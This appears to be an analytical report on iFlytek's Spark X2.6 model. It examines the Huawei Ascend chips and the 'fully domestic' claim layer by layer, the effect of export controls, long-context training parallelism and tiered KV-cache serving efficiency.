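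X2.6 was therefore probably trained on 910B or 910C chips, or a mixture, though the 950 may have been used late in training or in serving. IT之家's *科大讯飞1024开发者节猛攒大招* (2026) fits this reading. It attributes Spark's earlier weakness in coding and agent work to the 910B's memory and bandwidth, and the improvement to engineering, without mentioning a new chip. If X2.6 was trained on the older chips, the result is more impressive than it would be on better hardware. iFlytek would also have missed the 950 part of its April plan, which could explain why it prefers not to name the chip.

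界面 also reports that iFlytek has adapted large-model training to two other Chinese chips, Cambricon's MLU590 and Hygon's BW1000. This gives the company some protection if Huawei cannot deliver enough chips, although Cambricon competes with Huawei for the same scarce Chinese memory. The report doesn't establish that either chip was used for X2.6.

### "Fully domestic", layer by layer

iFlytek uses two phrases that are easy to run together. 全国产算力, "fully domestic computing power", concerns hardware. 全栈自主可控, "independent and controllable across the full stack", is broader and takes in software and the model itself. How well either phrase holds up depends on the layer.

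The "fully domestic" claim is strongest for **chip design**. Huawei's subsidiary HiSilicon designs the Ascend chips around its own processor cores, but the 950 also contains small general-purpose processors that use an instruction set from the British company Arm, according to Lockwood. Anyone with Huawei's documentation can check this part of the claim.

**Fabrication** is less certain. CSET believes that the Chinese foundry SMIC makes the 910B on its 7-nanometre process. Accounts of the 910C conflict. Lockwood attributes its dies to SMIC, while Epoch AI cites a teardown of a finished chip that found dies from the Taiwanese foundry TSMC. Both can be right if Huawei used up a stock of TSMC dies and then switched to SMIC, since Epoch AI writes only that "many" of the 910C's dies reportedly came from TSMC. Dies made in China also depend on foreign equipment. SMIC prints its most advanced chips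 with older lithography machines, chiefly from the Dutch company ASML, and Epoch AI does not expect Chinese machines for more advanced chips until after 2030.

The claim is weakest for **memory**. The teardown found HBM from South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix in the 910C. Chinese firms had stockpiled more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before the December 2024 controls, and Epoch AI estimates that Huawei has also used smuggled ones. China's main memory maker, CXMT, was producing very little HBM at the start of 2026. A cluster of 910B or 910C chips running by the summer of 2026 therefore almost certainly contains Korean memory, especially if it dates back to 2023.

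Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026. It expects 750,000 to be 950PRs, which use a slower type of memory that CXMT could supply, and 240,000 to be 950DTs with Chinese HBM. The other 510,000 (430,000 910Cs and 80,000 950DTs) would depend on foreign HBM. Chips with all-Chinese memory were therefore becoming possible while iFlytek was training X2.6, but they are the ones it seems least likely to have used.

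Huawei is strong in the **interconnect**, the network that lets thousands of chips work on one model. Its CloudMatrix 384 system links 384 910C chips using its own connection technology, compared with 72 chips in Nvidia's standard rack. This shows that a Chinese option exists, but iFlytek has not described the network in Feixing or said where its optical parts come from.

The **software** is only partly Chinese. Ascend chips run on Huawei's CANN, the counterpart of Nvidia's CUDA. On top of CANN, SparkLLM's instructions use vLLM and SGLang, two model-serving programs that began in American university research, and the Transformers library from Hugging Face, a company based in New York. All three are open source, so a US export ban could not easily cut off access to them. That makes "controllable" a fair description, though "domestic" is not. The instructions cover only how to run the small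 models, and iFlytek has not published the software it uses for training.

The hardware claim does not cover training data, which is probably not all Chinese, since even the small models support more than 200 languages. There is no description of the cloud model's training data.

It is also unclear whether Spark was **distilled from foreign models**. If a Spark model had learned by imitating an American one, some of its ability would come from computing done on Nvidia chips, even if its own training ran entirely on Chinese ones. SparkLLM says that its teacher models came from its own reinforcement learning, which suggests that the last stage of training didn't use foreign models. But it describes the examples for supervised fine-tuning only as a carefully curated corpus, and doesn't say who or what wrote them. There is no public evidence that iFlytek used foreign models in this way. Finding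 American chatbots' typical phrasing in the downloadable model's output would prove little, because the web is full of their text and any model trained on it picks up some of their habits.

Nobody can settle the hardware question by examining the model either, because its weights carry no reliable mark of the chips that computed them. Outsiders would need to inspect the cluster or read a technical report that gives the number and type of chips, the speed achieved and the failures along the way. Without that evidence, the most defensible meaning of "fully domestic" is that iFlytek used accelerators designed in China and no Nvidia chips. That is credible, because iFlytek has had little legal access to anything else and has worked with Huawei for years. If the phrase means that every important part was made in China, the claim is very probably false.

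### Other models trained on Chinese chips

界面 describes Spark as the first model to complete both training and inference on a fully domestic base, but Huawei has the better claim. In April 2021 it presented PanGu-α, a language model with up to 200 billion parameters, trained on 2,048 of Huawei's original Ascend 910 chips. TSMC made those chips, so a strict definition of "fully domestic" might exclude PanGu-α, but under that definition the origin of the memory in iFlytek's cluster would matter too.

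Huawei followed it in May 2025 with Pangu Ultra MoE, which has 718 billion parameters, more than twice as many as X2.6. Its engineers trained it on about 6,000 Ascend chips and published a paper explaining how they did it and reporting that training ran at 30% of the chips' theoretical speed. X2.6 has no comparable documentation.

Zhipu, a Beijing company, announced in January 2026 that it had trained GLM-Image, an image generator of about 16 billion parameters, on Ascend chips from start to finish. When it released GLM-5, a much larger language model, the following month, it stressed that the model runs on several makes of Chinese chip. Running a model on these chips is easier than training one on them, and reports often blur the difference.

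The most serious rival is Meituan, best known for food delivery. Its LongCat-2.0 came out at the end of June 2026 with 1.6 trillion parameters, more than five times as many as X2.6, and 每日经济新闻 reported that it had already reached the world's top three on a ranking under an anonymous name. Meituan says it trained the model on a cluster of 50,000 domestic accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether that claim is technically plausible, so the claim deserves the same caution as iFlytek's.

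Work on DeepSeek's models shows how much depends on the stage of training. Chinese media reports, relayed by Global Times, say a team led by the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute post-trained DeepSeek-V4-Pro on the Ascend 910C. Post-training starts from a finished network and usually takes a small share of the total compute. DeepSeek had earlier attempted full training of its R2 model on Ascend. According to Epoch AI, it could not complete a run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* likewise attributes a delay in DeepSeek's next model to Huawei's chips.

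iFlytek has done well by comparison, as it has kept training successive models on this hardware when a stronger laboratory gave up. IT之家 calls Spark the only mainstream model of the past three years trained entirely on Chinese chips. In *科大讯飞的AI预期，兑现了多少？*, AIX财经 (2026) makes the narrower claim that in April iFlytek was the only Chinese AI stock to use domestic chips from training through to serving. Neither claim rules out Huawei having done the same, because its models had fewer users and its shares are not listed.

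The newer claim is harder to accept. Liu said that X2.6 achieved a breakthrough in coding and agent ability on fully domestic compute "for the first time" (首次), which could mean a first for iFlytek or a first for anyone. It may well be a first for iFlytek, but calling it a first for anyone would require setting aside LongCat-2.0, a bigger model released almost four months earlier. IT之家, though favorable about the launch, says that training on domestic chips is no longer rare and that iFlytek will now have to stand out by using them better than others do.

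### What such models say about export controls

One view is that models like X2.6 show the export controls backfiring, because Chinese companies cut off from Nvidia had to make domestic chips work, and each success makes the next one easier. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei’s Ascend and Kunpeng progress* adds that Chinese buyers are increasingly under orders to buy local chips, which guarantees Huawei customers. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and are starting to train them, and suggests that the centre of AI development could eventually move to China. Epoch AI is sceptical overall but accepts part of the argument: developers who push Ascend chips hard expose faults, and the software improves as Huawei fixes them.

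The opposing argument is about quantity. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Huawei will produce chips with the computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s, compared with 23 million for Nvidia, which puts Huawei's output at less than 4% of Nvidia's. If Huawei used only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory (HBM), that share could stay around 1% through 2028. Even if it smuggled in ten times its domestic HBM supply in 2028, it would reach only about 11%.

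*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate the power of Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia, then works out which chips Huawei could have installed there. It estimates the campus's computing capacity as equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90% confidence range of 36,000 to 141,000. That makes it one of the largest AI data centres in China, with about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

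The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* concludes that Washington should keep the export controls. It calculates that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029. It also claims that even a hundredfold rise in production by 2027 would leave Huawei below half of Nvidia's output, which is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's numbers. A hundredfold rise from 880,000 would be 88 million, nearly four times what Nvidia makes now.

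A rough estimate for X2.6 helps decide between the two views. Pretraining the cloud model on as much text as the small ones would have taken the 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations calculated earlier. Ten thousand 910B chips running at 30% of their maximum speed would finish in 35 days. Such a cluster has the arithmetic capacity of about 4,000 H100s, or 5% of the Inner Mongolia site. Based on Epoch AI's estimate, Huawei makes enough chips in a year for about 200 such clusters.

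So the export controls were never likely to stop a determined company from training a model of this size, and X2.6 is weak evidence that they have failed. They are a greater constraint on a laboratory that wants hundreds of thousands of chips to train one model, run many experiments at once or serve millions of users. LongCat-2.0 would be a better test, if Meituan's account of its cluster is accurate. Relying on Chinese chips did slow iFlytek, which by Liu's own figures spent years training at about a quarter of its competitors' speed. Epoch AI finds that Chinese laboratories still choose Nvidia hardware when they can get it.

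## Training on long tasks with little memory and bandwidth

Liu described iFlytek's earlier attempts at million-token training as 装不下、训不动, roughly "it doesn't fit, and it won't train", according to 钛媒体's *科大讯飞刘庆峰：讯飞星火X2.6全国产算力训练，押注端侧模型"绕开"封锁*. Long examples take up too much memory, and they leave much of a cluster idle. iFlytek says its "dynamic parallel training for long tasks" now handles both problems and makes training on very long inputs about four times as efficient. The company does not appear to have published a paper on the method, but other developers have described similar ones in detail, which gives a fair idea of how it probably works and how large a gain to expect.

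### Why long examples leave chips idle

Each training step runs the model forward to make predictions, then backward through its layers to calculate how each weight should change. The backward pass uses intermediate results from the forward pass, called activations, so the chips have to store them. The memory needed grows in proportion to the length of the text. Suppose the cloud model has 60 layers and represents each token by 6,144 numbers between layers. Even if the system stores only the input to each layer and recomputes the rest, a sequence of 8,192 tokens takes 5.6 GiB. A sequence of 1,048,576 tokens takes 720 GiB, more than twelve 64 GB chips can hold.

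The arithmetic in attention grows faster, with the square of the length. If we also assume the model has 64 query heads of size 128, attention takes about an eighth as much arithmetic as the parameters at 8,192 tokens, about four times as much at 256K, and about sixteen times as much at a million.

Developers fit long sequences into memory with **context parallelism**, which splits one sequence across several chips. Each chip then needs keys and values that other chips hold. *HyDra* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study of training at Tencent, compares two ways to exchange them. In the ring method, chips pass blocks of keys and values in a circle until each chip has received every block. Adding chips reduces the arithmetic per chip but not the traffic. In the other method, Ulysses, the chips swap data so that each one handles the whole sequence for a few attention heads. Adding chips reduces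 the traffic per chip, but a group can't have more chips than there are heads.

Most training text is short. In the 256K-token training data that Fan and colleagues examined, more than 85% of sequences were under 2,000 tokens and fewer than 0.6% were over 32,000. The long sequences teach the model to use distant context, so every batch mixes a few of them with many short ones. This mix creates a further problem because chips must wait for one another at several points in a step, such as when a mixture-of-experts layer sends tokens to experts on other chips.

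Fan and colleagues measured how long chips waited for one another in a Tencent job with more than 11,000 GPUs. In one case, a chip spent 70 milliseconds on attention while the other 31 chips in its group finished in about 12 milliseconds and waited. Some portions of a batch took five times as long to run as others with a similar number of tokens per chip. Each portion passed through nine groups of chips in turn, with each group holding some of the model's layers, so one slow portion delayed all nine groups. Idle gaps took up 46% of the time in the iteration the team traced.

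### One long sequence and 128 short ones

In a batch with one sequence of 1,048,576 tokens and 128 sequences of 8,192, the long sequence makes up half the tokens. If the attention arithmetic for one short sequence is 1 unit, then under the same assumptions the arithmetic for the parameters is about 8 units for every 8,192 tokens, so a short sequence needs about 9 units in all. The long sequence needs 128 × 8 = 1,024 units for the parameters and 128² = 16,384 for attention, a total of 17,408.

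Suppose there are 256 chips, each with room for the activations of 8,192 tokens. Dividing the batch by tokens puts one short sequence on each of 128 chips and spreads the long one over the other 128. Every chip's memory is equally full, but the chips with the short sequences sit idle for 93% of the step. A scheduler that divides the batch by work would give the long sequence 240 chips, and the other 16 would each process eight short sequences in turn.

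| Division | Chips for the long sequence | Units on each of them | Units on each other chip | Length of the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By tokens | 128 | 136 | 9 | 136 |
| By work | 240 | 72.5 | 72 | 72.5 |

The second layout is 1.9 times as fast on the same chips. Communication would reduce that gain somewhat, because the long sequence is spread over more chips.

If the next batch has no long sequence, the best layout is one short sequence per chip. A fixed layout with groups of 128 chips would still cut each short sequence into 64-token pieces, and the chips would exchange keys and values for no benefit. So the layout has to change from batch to batch.

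### iFlytek's method and its likely relatives

iFlytek's public description is short. 澎湃新闻 reports that the method assigns computing resources according to the length of the task. 界面 adds that it separates long and short tasks automatically and then schedules them together in several ways.

This closely matches a family of methods called **dynamic context parallelism**, though the link is an inference from the wording. *FlexSP* (Wang, 2024) described an early version that chooses a combination of group sizes to suit the sequence lengths in each training step. *DCP* (2025) likewise builds a new layout for every iteration. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) describes the version in Nvidia's training library, which chooses the number of chips for each portion of a batch while deciding which short sequences to pack together.

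How evenly the scheduler spreads work depends on what it measures. Fan and colleagues found the fivefold differences in a Tencent job that already used Nvidia's dynamic method. The differences persisted because that method gives each sequence just enough chips to fit in memory. Fan and colleagues' system, HyDra, estimates the attention work and aims for the same load on every chip. It places Ulysses groups inside a small ring to split a sequence across more chips than Ulysses alone allows. If iFlytek's "length" means only the number of tokens, its scheduler would leave much of the imbalance in place.

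Part of the method predates X2.6. 机器之心's *万卡国产训推之后，科大讯飞开始让AI反哺算力* (2026) reported in September that X2.5 used long-sequence parallelism with dynamic load balancing, which iFlytek's engineers said made training on long text at least 30% more efficient. They also said that compressing the data sent between chips and sending it during calculation added 10%, and that their new attention routines ran more than twice as fast as the basic ones.

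According to the same article, the X2.5 cloud model uses sparse attention, in which each token draws on a selected subset of earlier tokens, and several layers share one selection. X2.6 probably kept this arrangement. If so, its attention work grows more slowly with length than in the example above, and balancing that work would help less.

### Training agents means waiting for their attempts

Reinforcement learning for agents has a different bottleneck, which is generating attempts at the tasks. The model has to make these attempts before the system can update the weights, and memory bandwidth limits how fast it can generate them. 界面 lists the higher cost of generating attempts among the obstacles to training agents on Chinese chips. Tools add delays, since the model may have to wait for a program to compile or a test to finish.

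Attempts also vary greatly in length. Suppose 64 attempts run in parallel on equal shares of a cluster, and 63 finish in ten minutes while one takes an hour. If the system waits for all of them before it updates the weights, nearly the whole cluster is idle for 50 minutes.

China Telecom has published a way around this for its model Xing4.1-Preview, which it trained on Huawei chips. According to 量子位's *8192张昇腾训出285B大模型！权重开源，32页训练手册全公开* (2026), the system generates attempts on one pool of chips and updates weights on another, so neither has to wait for the other. When new weights are ready, the system pauses the unfinished attempts, saves their files and progress, loads the weights and continues. A long attempt may therefore come from several versions of the model. The system records which version generated each part, because training on output from outdated weights makes reinforcement learning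 less reliable.

iFlytek has not said whether its dynamic method covers this stage. The word it uses, 任务 ("task"), could refer to an agent's job or to a training example. The one detailed figure it has given concerns a fixed quantity of data, which suggests that it measured ordinary training on existing text.

### Where a fourfold gain could come from

That figure appears in a second article from 界面. iFlytek says that on Feixing-2, a cluster of 10,000 cards, training on "2000B" of data (presumably 2 trillion tokens) at a length of 256K used to take 4.5 months and now takes 1.2. That is 3.75 times as fast, which iFlytek rounds to four. The 256K length is a quarter of the advertised context window.

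Tencent's speedups in production were smaller. On 2,048 GPUs at the same length, Fan and colleagues made training 1.33 to 1.90 times as fast as with a fixed layout. The speedup was larger on a 512-GPU test system, where HyDra averaged 2.48 times the speed of Nvidia's dynamic method.

The closest comparison in model size and hardware is the China Telecom model described in *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026). It has 285 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active, and a context window of 1 million tokens. China Telecom pretrained it on 8,192 Ascend 910C cards and also needed to balance long sequences. 量子位 puts the total gain from changes to the training system at 15–30%, with larger gains on long sequences.

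The example above also shows how much balancing could contribute at 256K. A sequence of that length needs 1,280 units, or 40 on each of 32 chips, while a chip with a short sequence needs 9. Perfect balancing could therefore gain at most 40/9, or about 4.4-fold, and would reach 3.75-fold only if the long sequences held about 5% of the tokens. If every sequence were 256K long, balancing their lengths would gain nothing.

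The 3.75-fold gain probably combines several improvements. Multiplying the September figures for attention routines, load balancing and communication gives about 2.9, which is too high because faster attention speeds up only part of the work. iFlytek has not said whether it measured the 4.5-month figure before making those changes or on the finished X2.5 system. If it measured before, X2.6 had to add only about a further 1.3-fold gain. If it used the finished system, the whole gain was new in October and would be far more impressive.

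Training appears to have been slow to begin with, which would help explain the large gain. Passing 2 trillion tokens through 30 billion active parameters takes 3.6 × 10²³ operations. Doing this in 4.5 months on 10,000 of the fastest 910B chips would use less than 1% of their theoretical speed, and doing it in 1.2 months would use about 3%. Including full attention, with every sequence at the maximum length, raises these figures to about 4% and 14%. Huawei reported 30% for its own large mixture-of-experts model, so either iFlytek's long-context training still uses its chips poorly or the job ran on only part of the cluster.

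### The remaining gap to Nvidia's H200

IT之家 reports that training on very long contexts and complex code was previously about five times less efficient on Chinese chips than on the H200. If iFlytek's claimed fourfold gain applies to the same work, the remaining gap is 1.25-fold, or 1.33-fold using the more exact gain of 3.75. However, the fivefold gap included complex code, while iFlytek claims the gain only for very long inputs.

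It also matters whether the comparison is between single chips. An H200 can do arithmetic about 2.5 times as fast as a 910B. For one 910B to come within a factor of 1.25 of one H200, iFlytek would have to use twice as large a share of its chips' peak speed as the H200's operator did. That is hard to believe if the H200 system was well tuned, given how low iFlytek's own share appears to be.

It is more plausible that iFlytek compared clusters of equal theoretical speed. It would then have gone from 20% of Nvidia's efficiency to about 80%, and would still need around three 910Bs to replace one H200. China Telecom's team makes the same kind of comparison, and 量子位 reports that it went from 60% to 93% of the efficiency of Nvidia hardware with the same nominal computing power. The team also mentioned an old industry claim that a 910B had only a fifteenth of an H200's efficiency out of the box.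 Because these starting points differ so much, the multiple by which a system improved is a poor guide to its final efficiency.

To check iFlytek's claim, outsiders would need the mix of sequence lengths and the number of tokens processed per second before and after the change. To check the comparison with Nvidia, they would also need the type and number of chips each side used, the arithmetic precision and the software on the H200s. They would also want evidence that the model still learns as much from each token. Fan and colleagues checked this by comparing training-loss curves over about 8,000 iterations.

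钛媒体 quotes Liu as saying that domestic computing power is still "nearly two generations" behind Nvidia, mainly in memory and bandwidth. 每日经济新闻 describes this more loosely as a generational gap. This is compatible with a small remaining gap to the H200, an older design that Nvidia has since followed with its Blackwell chips. Liu also expects domestic computing power to match Nvidia's within two years. That looks optimistic, since even Huawei's new 950DT has only a little over half the H200's 16-bit arithmetic speed.

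### How long X2.6 took to train

The launch reports differ on how long X2.6 took. 吕 says two to three months, while 界面 quotes Liu as saying two to three training runs ("2-3次训练"). Liu had just contrasted iFlytek's old training time of a year with other companies' three months, and said that training was now four times as fast. That would cut a year to three months, which fits 吕's figure.

Both accounts can be true. If a long-context run took 1.2 months, two runs would take 2.4 months and three would take 3.6. If each run took two to three months, the total would be four to nine months, and the work would have started between late January and late June. Or 界面 may have misheard "months" as "runs", since Liu was comparing months in the previous sentence.

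The earlier estimate of 35 days for pretraining helps to show whether two to three months is realistic. It applies the rule of 6 × active parameters × tokens, which gives 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations, and rests on these assumptions:

| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 30 billion | Published for the cloud model |
| Training tokens | 20 trillion | Known only for the small X2.5 models |
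| Chips | 10,000 | Reported size of the cluster |
| Speed per chip | 400 trillion operations per second | Fastest 910B; the chip used for X2.6 is undisclosed |
| Share of that speed achieved | 30% | Huawei's result with a different model |

A chip speed of 320 trillion operations per second, which better fits the slower versions of the 910B, would raise the estimate to 43 days. At 20% utilization instead of 30%, the range would be 52 to 65 days. Assuming a 910B is reasonable because 机器之心 reports that iFlytek used a cluster of 10,000 910B cards to pretrain and post-train X2.5. It also reports that the machines did useful training more than 97% of the time, so failures would add only a day or two.

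The rule leaves out attention, which is acceptable for short sequences but not for long ones. If iFlytek followed the pretraining with 2 trillion tokens at a context length of 256K, that stage would add 1.2 months by the company's own estimate, for a total of about 72 to 80 days. That fits the reported two to three months but leaves little time for reinforcement learning or failed runs. At the old speed, the long-context stage alone would have taken 4.5 months, several times as long as pretraining on ten times as much text.

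Starting from X2.5 would have let iFlytek skip pretraining. A long-context run of 1.2 months would fit into the 45 days between the two releases, although post-training would have had to overlap with it or be very short. The training time is plausible whether X2.6 was a new model or a continuation of X2.5, so we can't use it to determine which.

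## Serving long tasks by storing and reusing earlier work

The chips that run X2.6 for users have the same shortage of memory as those used to train it. iFlytek says it has made serving the model 4.5 times as efficient for long tasks, and that the cache hit rate has risen from 63% to 95.7%. The two figures are related because a system that keeps the results of earlier steps has less to compute at the next one.

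### One session, step by step

A language model doesn't retain earlier requests, so at each step of a task the harness resends the whole context with the latest result added at the end.

The server first checks whether it already holds keys and values for the beginning of the request. *Prefix Cache*, part of the documentation for the Ascend serving program MindIE, describes a common way to do this. The software keeps the results of finished sessions in a hash table, an index it can search by content, and looks there for the same sequence of tokens. The match must start at the first token and have no gaps, because the stored results for each token depend on all the text before it. A harness that put the current time at the top of every request would prevent the server from reusing stored results for anything after it.

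Prefill then processes the tokens that the server did not find in the cache. At step 20 of the 40-step code repair from the first section, it processes 2,500 tokens with the cache intact and 247,500 without it.

At the cache size assumed in the chip comparison, the cache for 250,000 tokens takes up 16 GB. During decoding, the chips read this cache and the active weights, about 46 GB in total, to produce each token for one user. A higher cache hit rate does not reduce this amount.

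Real coding sessions can be even more repetitive. For *DualPath*, a study by DeepSeek and two Beijing universities, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected traces of coding tasks that averaged 157 rounds. The context averaged 32,700 tokens, of which only 429 were new in each round, so a perfect cache would have a hit rate of 98.7%.

### How earlier work gets lost

After the model's weights are loaded, a server of eight 910Bs has 219 GB of memory free, enough for 13 sessions of 250,000 tokens each. To fit a fourteenth, the system has to delete some stored data or move it elsewhere.

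Deleting stored work hurts agents most because they often pause while a tool runs. *ThunderAgent* (2026) describes how the server gives the idle session's memory to a new request, then has to process the whole context again when the tool finishes, which pushes out another session. It found that this made requests take up to 7.14 times as long on two servers with eight Nvidia H100s each. The problem therefore affects Nvidia chips too, though it appears sooner on chips with less memory.

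In the 40-step repair, a hit rate of 63% would mean that the server lost the session's cache before about 14 of the 39 later steps. At 95.7%, it would lose the cache about once every two sessions.

A simple time limit is a poor way to decide which caches to delete. Chen, Waddington and colleagues (2026), in *The Storage View Of KV Cache*, examined 15 workloads and found that paused sessions often hold much of the memory. In one Chinese chat service, deleting caches after a minute without activity would have preserved only 22% of the reuse within sessions. Waiting five minutes would have preserved 73%, but results from finished sessions would have taken up about half the space.

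Moving idle caches to slower storage avoids much of this dilemma. Processing 250,000 tokens again would take the eight 910Bs about 16 seconds at 30% of their theoretical speed, not counting attention. Loading the 16 GB cache is faster if the storage delivers more than about 1 GB per second, which a single modern solid-state drive (SSD) can do. On eight H200s, the threshold would be about 2.5 GB per second because they recompute the text faster. Storage therefore saves more time on slower chips, and Chinese companies can buy it much more easily than fast accelerators.

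### What the four layers probably are

iFlytek calls its system the first four-layer KV cache on fully domestic equipment. The fullest description, in 光锥智能's *从暴力堆卡到精细设计* (2026), is that it moves rarely used ("cold") data down to cheap storage and keeps frequently used ("hot") data where the chips can reach it quickly. The article does not name the layers.

界面 attributes the old hit rate to shortages of both chip memory and host memory, the ordinary memory attached to a server's main processors. These are probably the first two layers. The layers below them may resemble those in published Chinese systems.

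The closest match is ParaCache, which the server maker Sugon announced in August. *中科曙光新一代词元加速方案* (陶然, 2026) lists its layers as chip memory, host memory, fast flash storage (local SSDs and a central flash system), and a large storage pool that all the servers share. Huawei's slightly different design, described in *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), combines the host memory of many servers into a single pool. Any chip can fetch data from this pool over Huawei's own network, and SSDs below it provide more space.

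Mooncake, an open-source system, also pools host memory across servers. The documentation for vLLM on Ascend explains how to use it with Huawei's servers and store overflow data on SSDs. So iFlytek would not have had to invent the basic arrangement, although making it work reliably across thousands of cards is a substantial job.

The layers are most likely, in order, chip memory, host memory, local disk and shared storage. iFlytek might instead count a server's own memory and the pooled memory of other servers as two layers, with disks making up the rest. The table uses the first reading. Its capacities and speeds are assumptions, except for the chip memory, which comes from the earlier calculation.

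| Layer | Capacity | Sessions of 250,000 tokens | Time to load one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip memory | 219 GB per server | 13 | None |
| Host memory | 1.5 TB per server | 93 | 0.16 s at 100 GB/s |
| Local SSDs | 30 TB per server | 1,875 | 1.6 s at 10 GB/s |
| Shared storage | 1,000 TB for the cluster | 62,500 | 3.2 s at 5 GB/s |

Loading a cache from even the slowest storage layer takes a fifth as long as recomputing the text. But in *PolarKV*, which describes a system from Alibaba Cloud, Zhang, Yang and colleagues warn that conventional layered caches often move a great deal of data between layers.

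Whether iFlytek was first depends on how it defines the claim. Sugon announced its four layers eight weeks before the X2.6 launch and says it tested them on a cluster of 100,000 cards. 光锥智能 words iFlytek's claim as a first for "large-scale" domestic equipment. That would be hard to defend unless Sugon's cluster, which is ten times the size of iFlytek's, contained foreign parts.

A fourth layer isn't essential for a high hit rate either. Xiaomi's cache has three layers (chip memory, host memory and SSDs) and averages a 93% hit rate, according to BestHub's *How Xiaomi’s MiMo V2.5 Achieves 99% API Price Cut*. But Xiaomi has less to store. Its hybrid attention reduces the cache to about a seventh of what full attention would need, according to Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.5 Series Inference Full-Link Optimization*. X2.6 uses dynamic sparse attention, according to 光锥智能. With that method, the chips normally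 read less of the cache but must store just as much, because any earlier token might be selected later.

### Dividing the work between different chips

iFlytek's second technique is distributed inference on "heterogeneous" domestic hardware (国产异构算力). 界面 reports that it deals with long tasks that do not fit in memory or run too slowly. Distributing a model over several servers gives it more memory and bandwidth to work with. Using different kinds of chip can help further, because prefill and decoding need different things.

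Many operators already run prefill and decoding on separate machines. The prefill servers load any stored results, process the new input and send the complete cache to the decoding servers, which write the answer. This keeps one user's long document from interrupting everyone else's output. Each group of servers can also use chips suited to its work, which is why Huawei sells the Ascend 950 in two versions.

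If iFlytek had both 910Bs and the newer 950DTs, it would make sense to run decoding on the 950DTs and prefill on the 910Bs, because the 950DT has 2.5 times the 910B's memory bandwidth but only 1.4 times its arithmetic speed. The two chips would need compatible cache formats, and the network would have to carry 16 GB for each 250,000-token session, or less if the decoding server already held part of the cache.

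iFlytek has not said which chips it combines. They could be two generations of Ascend or chips from several makers. 界面 mentions work on Cambricon and Hygon chips, but for training. "Heterogeneous" can also describe an ordinary server in which the main processors and the accelerators share the work, so the term alone does not prove that X2.6 runs on a mixture of accelerators.

The cluster is also poorly described. Global Times calls it a domestic inference cluster of 10,000 cards, while 光锥智能 says that X2.6 was both trained and served on Feixing-2, which also has 10,000 cards. These are probably the same machines. If so, users and the next training run have to share them. If all the cards were 910Bs and all of them served X2.6, their chip memory could hold about 16,000 sessions of 250,000 tokens at once.

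### "Adaptive storage-compute co-inference"

The third technique is called 自适应存算协同推理. 澎湃新闻 lists it with the other two but doesn't explain it. In the Sugon article, 陶然 uses 存算协同 ("storage and compute working together") to describe a general shift in the industry towards managing stored caches as part of inference. iFlytek's version is probably a scheduler that decides, for each request, whether to load a stored result or recompute it, and which server should do the work.

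Such decisions matter because a high hit rate can make loading stored data the bottleneck. At step 20 of the code repair, eight 910Bs would need about 0.16 seconds to process the 2,500 new tokens. Loading the other 16 GB from storage would take 0.32 seconds, so the chips would spend half their time waiting for data. This assumes a loading speed of 50 GB per second, the top speed of the storage link in the Nvidia server design that Wu and colleagues describe.

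Wu and colleagues found this imbalance in DeepSeek's system, where the prefill servers' storage links were full while the decoding servers' links were almost idle. They added a second route that loads some caches through the decoding servers and passes them to the prefill servers over the faster network between chips. In online serving, this nearly doubled the number of requests the system could handle.

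Sparse attention makes the imbalance worse because it reduces computation but not the amount of cache to load. According to Wu and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 loads about 5 GB of cache per quadrillion operations, while its sparse-attention successor loads 13 to 36 GB. If iFlytek's model behaves similarly, a scheduler that keeps the storage links evenly busy could help as much as the extra layers.

Better scheduling can also prevent cache losses. *CacheWise* (2026) presents a system for coding agents that first runs requests whose caches are still in memory. The system also uses information about the current tool to predict which sessions will soon return. It cut cache deletions by a factor of 2 to 2.6 and completed sessions up to about 3.5 times as fast. These results make gains of the size iFlytek reports plausible.

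### Why 8.6 times less recomputation gives a smaller gain

At a cache hit rate of 63%, the chips process 37% of the input tokens. At 95.7% they process 4.3%, about 8.6 times fewer. The cache saves the model from reprocessing old input, but the model still has to generate each answer token by token, so 界面 goes too far in writing that many tasks can now get their results directly without recomputation.

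Over the 40 steps of the code repair, the harness sends 9.95 million input tokens, of which the chips process 3.68 million at the old hit rate and 428,000 at the new one. The table assumes a server with one user, 500 output tokens per step, and chips that reach 30% of their theoretical arithmetic speed and their full memory bandwidth. It leaves out attention arithmetic in prefill, loading from storage, and tool running time.

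| Server and phase | 63% hit rate | 95.7% hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Eight 910Bs, prefill | 230 s | 27 s |
| Eight 910Bs, decoding | 72 s | 72 s |
| Eight 910Bs, total | 302 s | 99 s |
| Eight H200s, total | 117 s | 35 s |

Prefill on the 910Bs becomes 8.6 times as fast, but the whole session becomes only about 3 times as fast. To reach 4.5 times, iFlytek would also have to cut decoding from 72 seconds to about 40, perhaps by distributing it over more suitable chips. For the higher hit rate alone to produce the 4.5-fold gain, recomputing old input would have had to take 88% of the original time. 吕 and 澎湃新闻 both credit the gain to all three techniques together, which fits the arithmetic better.

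"Efficiency" (推理效率) could mean several things. iFlytek may have measured the output per chip, the cost per task or the time a user waits, and these don't all improve together. Serving more users at once, for example, usually increases output per chip but makes each user wait longer. Sugon's announcement is more specific. Sugon reports that the first token of an answer to a 120,000-token input takes 0.4 seconds, a reduction of as much as 98.5%. It also reports up to 27 times the throughput with many users, which shows how large such multiples can be when the baseline is poor.

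### A hit rate depends on the traffic

Part of the rise to 95.7% could have come from a change in what iFlytek measured. Chen and colleagues calculated the highest hit rates possible for different workloads with unlimited storage. The limit was 74% for a collection of ordinary chats and 71% for a set of questions about retrieved documents. It was only 20% for a research agent that called the model nearly 40 times per task, because the agent divided the work among many short, separate contexts.

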